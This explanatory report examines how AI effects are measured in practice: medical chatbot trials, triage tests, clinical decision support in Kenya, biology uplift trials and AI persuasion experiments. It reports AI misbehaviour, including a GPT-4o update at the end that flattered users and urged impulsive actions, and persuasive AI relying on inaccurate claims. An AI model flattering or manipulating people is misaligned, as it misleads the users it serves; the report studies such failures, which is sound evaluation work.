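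The comparison of treatment times covers only the 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, so it leaves out anyone with a blocked artery who never got one. Suppose that alert software saves 11 minutes for 90% of patients but misses the other 10%, who then wait an extra hour because staff have come to rely on the alerts. The average saving falls to 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.9 minutes, and the missed patients are much worse off. If some of them never have the procedure, their delay won't appear in the treatment times.

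### Removing posts and reducing exposure

Social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules, and often publish how many posts they remove and what share of those the software found before any user complained. Both numbers measure how much work the system does. **Prevalence** is the share of all views that are of violating posts. If people view posts 10 billion times in three months and 5 million of those views are of violating posts, prevalence is 0.05%.

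Removals and exposure can rise at the same time. For example, spammers might start posting large numbers of near-identical messages, which the software recognises almost immediately. In the same period, a few violent videos that it doesn't recognise might become popular.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Posts removed | 900,000 | 1,900,000 |
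| Share of removals found automatically | 90% | 97% |
| Average views before removal | 2 | 1 |
| Posts missed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average views of missed posts | 32 | 81 |
| Views of violating posts | 5 million | 10 million |
| Prevalence among 10 billion views | 0.05% | 0.10% |

The platform removes more than twice as many posts, finds more of them automatically and removes them sooner. It also removes a larger share of all violating posts (95% instead of 90%). Yet users see twice as much violating content, because the posts the software misses get most of the views.

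Another weakness of the share found automatically is that it counts only posts the platform removes. Suppose that software finds 810,000 of these posts and user reports lead to another 90,000 removals, so the automatic share is 90%. If the platform hides its report button and reports lead to only 30,000 removals, the share rises to 96%, although the software still finds 810,000 posts.

A fall in removals can be equally misleading. It might mean the software has stopped working, or that fewer people are posting abuse because they expect to be caught. Prevalence helps distinguish these cases, since it should rise if the software has stopped working and fall if fewer people are posting abuse.

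Measuring prevalence takes more work. Nobody can inspect 10 billion views, so a platform has to draw a random sample of views and have people label the posts. It has to sample views instead of posts so that a video with a million views is a million times as likely to be chosen as one with a single view. The sample must also be large. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violations, and anywhere from one to ten would be unsurprising. With 100,000 views, the platform would expect about 50 violations at 0.05% and 100 at 0.10%, so it could usually distinguish those two rates.

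Prevalence measures exposure, not harm. It gives the same weight to a view of a crude insult and a view of a threat that frightens someone into leaving their home. Because it is an average, it can also hide a small group of users who see most of the violating content. The platform also writes the rules, so it can lower prevalence by deciding that some kinds of post no longer violate them.

### When speed or volume is informative

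Delay is part of the outcome when harm grows while people wait, as it does for a stroke patient or a driver about to hit someone. But a faster component helps only if it shortens the whole wait. If software reads a scan in one minute instead of 30, but the surgeon won't arrive for two hours, the patient may not be treated any sooner. Similarly, at the software company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers. The time from a patient's arrival to treatment, or from a bug report to a working fix, is therefore a more informative measure than the time the AI system takes.

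Throughput is part of the outcome when people are harmed by going without a service. If a clinic has a long waiting list, seeing more patients is good for those who would otherwise wait, provided that the quality of care doesn't fall too far. How far is too far depends on the cost of errors. Suppose that a system handles n cases an hour with error rate e, each correct case produces a benefit b, and each error does damage c. The net benefit per hour is

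n × [(1 − e)b − ec]

If b is 1 and c is 19, an error does 19 times as much damage as a correct case does good. At 100 cases an hour and a 2% error rate, the net benefit is 98 − 38 = 60. Doubling the number of cases raises it to 120 if the error rate stays at 2%, but lowers it to 40 if the error rate rises to 4%. In this example, doubling the volume lowers the net benefit once the error rate exceeds 3.5%. An operator can't tell from a throughput log whether the error rate is above that level.

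Volume is probably easiest to interpret when the system can't generate more cases for itself, although the breast screening trial is only one success and isn't much evidence for a general rule. In that trial, the software didn't affect how many women came to be screened, so a lower workload meant that radiologists were doing the same job with less effort. AI coding tools produce the items that the company counts, and the number can rise without anyone needing the extra code. Removals depend on how much abuse people post, and a bad customer-service chatbot creates some of its own workload.

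In all of these settings, someone has to check the outcome independently of the system that is getting faster. In breast screening, later diagnoses provide this check. For a self-driving car, the number of miles driven is informative only alongside its crash rate. For code, He and colleagues recommend that companies with a target for output also set targets for how much code people review and how closely. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, so that reviewers don't have to decide under pressure from a growing queue.

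## Trials of medical advice from chatbots

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests, but 45% to 69% on tests modelled on clinical practice. Asking a chatbot about a headache also differs from setting it an exam, because the person has to describe the headache, make sense of the reply and decide what to do, and any of these steps can go wrong.

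### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios, whose underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

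The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

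| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, then about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Only 43% of all answers gave the right action, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

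Choosing the right action probably matters more for someone's health than identifying the condition. A person who mistakes a brain bleed for a migraine but still goes to hospital will be seen by a doctor. The trial detected no effect of the chatbots on people's choice of action, either good or bad.

### Where the advice was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out at what point the models' knowledge was lost. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69%. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers.

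Some of the drop from 95 to 69 occurred because participants left out important information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete message. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

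The larger loss of accuracy came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. A model that listed fewer possibilities, or explained which was most likely, might have helped participants more than one with more medical knowledge.

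The ranking of the models also changed from step to step. Command R+ scored lowest at identifying relevant conditions when tested alone (90.8%), but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users (73.2%). Its users nevertheless named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Even so, a health service choosing between the three models would have learned little from how they scored when tested alone.

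### Exam questions and simulated patients

Most developers don't run trials with 1,298 people before releasing a model, so a cheaper test that gave the same result would be very useful. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. They added both after registering their trial plan, so this part of the work is more exploratory than the main comparison.

One was MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score with the results of the people who had used it. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten scenarios and two tasks. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

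The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a model's good score on questions about gallstones was little guide to how well people given the gallstones scenario would do. Developers therefore cannot correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam scores. The weak correlation may be partly noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on brain bleeds.

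The other test replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o. The researchers told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, to use plain language and not to invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for 300 conversations in all.

These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. Their choices also varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

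Simulated results were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher for choice of action, real people scored only 2 to 3.3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores. Ten scenarios per model give only rough estimates, but none of the margins of error came close to the 10 points that a perfect guide would give.

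GPT-4o was given the whole scenario and summarises text well, so as a simulated patient it probably left out less than a person would. A simulator built from transcripts of real conversations might be more realistic, but it would still have to be checked against people who weren't in those transcripts. As with benchmarks, a bad result from simulated patients is more informative than a good one.

The trial has important limits. The participants were paid £2.25 each and weren't ill, so nobody's health depended on the answer. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to read the reply properly. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may already know how to look up.

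All three models date from 2024, and newer ones might give better results, particularly if they ask more questions before answering. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on respiratory questions. On high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. But this study also tested models without users, and tests of that kind failed to predict the results of the Oxford trial.

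### Emergencies missed in a test

A test can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage) in 51.6% of emergencies.

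The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 variants with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

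The 51.6% rate is 33 errors in 64 responses to four cases. The cases were two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of 128 responses. Combining the two sets of responses would lower the rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure measures how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because the cases were not chosen to match what users ask about.

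When a 27-year-old patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants, but in none of them after the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message. This alarming result had nothing to do with the letters, and the patient's risk was the same, so it looks like a real fault. It doesn't show how often people in crisis include their blood tests.

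Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much the under-triage rate depended on the test's format. Their first study, released in March 2026, was a partial replication that used 17 scenarios of their own and five general-purpose models, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time with ordinary patient-style messages.

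The difference was most striking in one asthma scenario, which each model answered 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times when it had to pick a letter, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Three of the five models therefore failed in the exam format in a way that a patient writing in the ordinary way would not have encountered.

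A later version of the paper adds a fuller replication that complicates this result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 cases, without the 16 variants, and changed the wording of the cases and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
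| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers gave the worst results. The under-triage rate for the same four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format, so the 51.6% figure can't be a fixed property of chatbots.

The 50% under-triage figure also overstates the danger. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was scored as C, the category for seeing a doctor within two days. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to test their blood sugar and ketones, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't do the test. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the two language models that graded the answers scored this advice as C. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23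 answers rated 20 as safe.

But it isn't clear that patients would be safe in practice. About 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Participants in the Oxford trial left out about half of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned, and a frightened patient might likewise remember "be seen today" and forget the rest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. They recommend tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies. A trial with people would still be needed to see whether patients follow the advice.

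The two sides disagree about how ordinary users would affect the error rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was probably lenient, because real people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real people can also answer follow-up questions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considered the Oxford and ChatGPT Health papers together and advised patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The Oxford trial supports that advice better, at least for the models it tested, because it measured people's decisions and had a control group.

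### Penda Health in Kenya

Chatbot advice may be more useful to people with medical training. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The clinician doesn't have to ask the right question, which removes one of the problems in the Oxford trial.

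*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The researchers also had language models rate the records. The table shows how much less often clinicians made errors with AI Consult.

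| Type of error | Doctors' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

GPT-4.1's ratings showed a fall in treatment errors about 1.7 times as large as the doctors' ratings did. The doctors' ratings were also an imperfect standard, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

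The raters saw only the written record. AI Consult comments on that record, so some clinicians may have written better notes without giving better care. This could partly explain why errors in the medical history fell the most.

Penda also turned one of the tool's signals into a target. Its managers tracked how often a visit ended with a red signal still showing, and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Clinicians could have achieved this by rewording their notes, as Goodhart's law would predict. But the gap in the doctors' ratings also widened after the campaign began. Treatment errors were 12.7% lower than in the group without the tool, compared with 4.3% lower beforehand. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that the measure stopped tracking the doctors' ratings within those few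 weeks.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 38% of patients answered, and Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, they would have needed about 24,000 answers per group, even before accounting for each clinician seeing many patients, and they had fewer than 8,000. The study therefore couldn't show whether fewer errors in the records meant that patients felt better.

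A later trial mainly measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of Kenyan doctors judged the cases.

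| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital stays | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio after adjusting for clinic and clinician was 0.77, which favours the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it), which probably explains the reversal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

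As in the earlier study, experts thought the records were better with the tool. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But more specific checks, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, showed no clear improvement, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

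Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that reduced treatment errors by about 13% in the earlier study. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, for example a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. A trial would need about 16,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, using their allowance for patients who share a clinician. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital stays, they cite calculations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

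Good advice also went unused, as it had in the Oxford trial. The experts reviewed 1,000 red signals and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix this, and better training for clinicians or a clearer display might do more for patients.

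Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who says she would have missed an infant's possible heart defect if AI Consult hadn't checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If Njeri had sent the child home, he might still have seemed well when a researcher phoned on day 14, in which case a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success.

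## Trials of help with dangerous tasks and of persuasion

Researchers can use the same kind of trial to find out whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous, provided that they have a safe task to stand in for it. One group has the system, the other does the same task without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

U = success rate with the AI system / success rate without it

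If U is 1, the system made no difference. If U is 5, people with the system succeeded five times as often.

### Choosing the comparison

The group without the system needs access to everything else people already use, such as search engines and textbooks. Suppose that 2% of people succeed at a task with no help, 10% with a search engine and 12% with a chatbot. The chatbot's U is 6 compared with no help, which looks alarming, but 1.2 compared with a search engine. The second figure is a better guide to what changes when a company releases the chatbot.

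Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. But a ratio can make a small problem look large. If AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, U is 5, but only four more people succeed out of every 1,000 who try. If AI raises it from 20% to 30%, U is only 1.5, but 100 more succeed. To estimate how many more attacks to expect, a government needs the difference in success rates and the number of people who would try.

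U is infinite if nobody succeeds without the system. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, it may also happen by chance. Suppose each group has 75 people, and 1% of people would succeed with or without AI. There is about a 25% chance that nobody in the comparison group succeeds and at least one person in the AI group does, which would make U infinite even though AI had no effect.

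Most safety tests don't involve users. Vaccaro and colleagues object that even developers who bring in experts usually ask them only to grade the model's answers. Red-teaming exercises tend to stop once the model has produced harmful text, so they don't test whether a person could have acted on it or found the same thing with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to test the model by itself. If the model scores 60% alone and people using it score 55%, they may just be copying its answers, and a better model would then help anyone able to do the same.

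The list covers nine published tests of help with harmful tasks, many of them small or poorly documented. In Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and U was 2.1. A later Anthropic report gives 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task, and another report gives 1.32 for reconstructing a virus. The list doesn't give the number of participants for these three results, so we can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

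### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most of these trials involved only reading and writing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials in a physical laboratory, which had eight and ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, which recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff taught them safety but not how to do the tasks.

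Participants attempted three core tasks as a proxy for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

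Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). U was therefore 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 300 to 400 people in each group.

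Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill and let the estimate for each task draw partly on the others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

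The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning a trial around the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Their example is a U of 5, which both intervals exclude. But if a U of 2 would be dangerous, the trial offers little reassurance.

People with AI seemed to get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, even on a one-sided test for a benefit.

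### Why written tests gave a different answer

Models had done much better on written tests. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8% of questions right on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

Novices with AI also do well on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of such tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and ordinary internet searches, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background typically did one programming task each. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so U was about 3.4, which is a large effect. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16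 times as accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had results from experts.

In one task, AI didn't help. Both groups received the scientific paper the task was based on, and the group with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for the group without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped most. Refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions may also have affected the result.

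Written tests don't measure manual skill. A novice can know that cells must stay free of contamination and still contaminate them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the manual work. If only 7% of novices can manage the hardest step, help with the other steps can't raise the share who complete the whole task above 7%.

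But a lack of manual skill can't explain everything. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, yet more than half of the participants managed it without AI. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. The models often gave wrong answers about both, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Experts who write precise questions and spot bad answers could get more help from the same model, and the biosecurity review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners.

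Participants also didn't make full use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 25.3% on a test of molecular biology, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. People using the models also did worse than the models alone in the Oxford medical trial. More practice might have helped, although laboratory participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully.

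The time limit may also have affected the results. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. The AI group got further through the steps, so more of its members might have finished with another month. Someone planning an attack could take a year, work with others and be far more determined than a paid volunteer.

The researchers supplied the materials, which affects the comparison in the opposite direction. Difficulty in buying materials can't explain why so few people finished. Outside the trial, a novice would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory without attracting attention, then carry out every step as one project. The trial could therefore overestimate what an ordinary novice would achieve alone and underestimate what a patient, well-funded group could do.

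Experts did not foresee the result. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. When the researchers later asked them to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of this risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the estimated risk. These estimates are opinions, and such outbreaks are too rare to check them against a count.

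### Opinions, signatures and donations

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than weapons work, because they can let an AI system persuade people to do something harmless. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, the existing alternative, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

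In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The humans included champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the fourth, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The table shows how much the AI systems and the humans changed people's answers or donations, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

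| | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, straight after | +12.9 points | +7.3 points |
| Agreement, 5 to 10 months later | +1.9 points | +0.4 points (not detectable) |
| Donation, straight after | +21.3p | +6.6p |
| New donation, about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p per person is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

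AI had the larger effect on both agreement and donations, so a researcher who had measured only agreement would have been right that AI was more persuasive. But the size of its advantage differed. In the attitude experiment that used canvassers from the same firm, AI's effect was about 1.9 times theirs. The AI system, its instructions and the topic all differed between the two experiments, so we can't attribute the change in the ratio to measuring donations instead of opinions.

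*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether one measure can stand in for the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to different models and persuasion strategies, then measured both participants' support for a real petition and whether they signed it. In the second of two studies, AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

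The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second study. Giving people information about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy combining several approaches). A developer who measured changes in opinion to find a model's most persuasive strategy would therefore have picked the least effective one for getting people to act.

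With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise, and the first result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found a plausible reason for a weak relation. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Measuring opinions can miss the effect on people who already agree but haven't yet acted.

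A change in opinion also doesn't show whether people were informed or misled. In the experiments with human experts, AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was closely correlated with how much people changed their minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. To judge whether an AI system is manipulating people, researchers have to check what it tells them as well as measure how much their opinions change.

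A donation is a real outcome for the charity, even if the donor would not give again four months later. It is still a proxy measure of safety, because someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus might not send their savings to a fraudster or change their vote. All the participants in these experiments were also paid to have the conversation, whereas most people can ignore a message from a stranger.

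### Why trials fall behind the models

Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR (2026). The AI group gained access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through because participants could already use models from the same companies. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. In September 2026, the biosecurity review still cited this trial of mid-2025 models as evidence on laboratory work.

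Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, but a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money was less of an obstacle, according to the METR post, which puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. A benchmark costs little to run again on a new model, but it becomes much less useful once models outscore the experts.

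Some of a trial's measurements stay useful after newer models come out. The 6.6% success rate among novices without AI is one example. Experts disagreed widely about that rate before the trial, and now if a study reports that 25% of novices succeed with a new model, readers can compare the two figures. Researchers would still need a new comparison group if the tasks, participants or other tools changed.

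Researchers also disagree about what trials should establish. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical tests make little sense for these studies, and that researchers should describe in detail how people use the system. That approach can reveal why people fail, which a success rate can't, and it works with few participants. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of how large the effect is.

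### How developers use tests and trials

Written tests are most useful for ruling out danger. A model that scores lower than an ordinary biology student probably can't guide a novice through advanced laboratory work, and a developer can run such a test in an afternoon. METR's post says that companies could rely on this argument until recently, when models began to outscore experts. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the trial's participants used models with high scores and still mostly failed. It is better to treat a high score as an early warning and investigate further.

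Developers also compare their models with others that are already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that its model did no better than similarly capable open models on two tests of laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. If people can already download an equally useful model, releasing another may add little risk. This argument assumes that the older models were safe enough to release, and successive developers could each use it while the total risk from their models grew. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the highest scorers on the virology test, but explains that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not whether the model could help someone carry out an attack from beginning to end.

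Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In those trials, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and U was about 2.5. This result was closer to the outcome than a benchmark score, but further from it than the laboratory trial because nobody tried to carry out the plans. Anthropic had no proof that novices could build a weapon, but decided that the result justified more caution.

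Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to estimate the uplift of new models. A statistical model fitted to those trials would predict U from benchmark scores, and a developer would run a new trial only if the predicted U was too high. This is sensible in principle, but there are too few trials to fit the model well. Two trials a year would give ten results after five years, many of them perhaps as imprecise as Hong and colleagues' result. New models would also score higher than any model in the trials, and the relation between U and benchmark scores might not hold at those higher scores.

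The METR post proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release, with trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still give a reasonable picture. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because filters take months to develop. If a later trial shows more uplift than expected, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. It can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before releasing a model for download.

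## Predictions made before release and behaviour afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It had performed well on nearly all of the company's checks before release.

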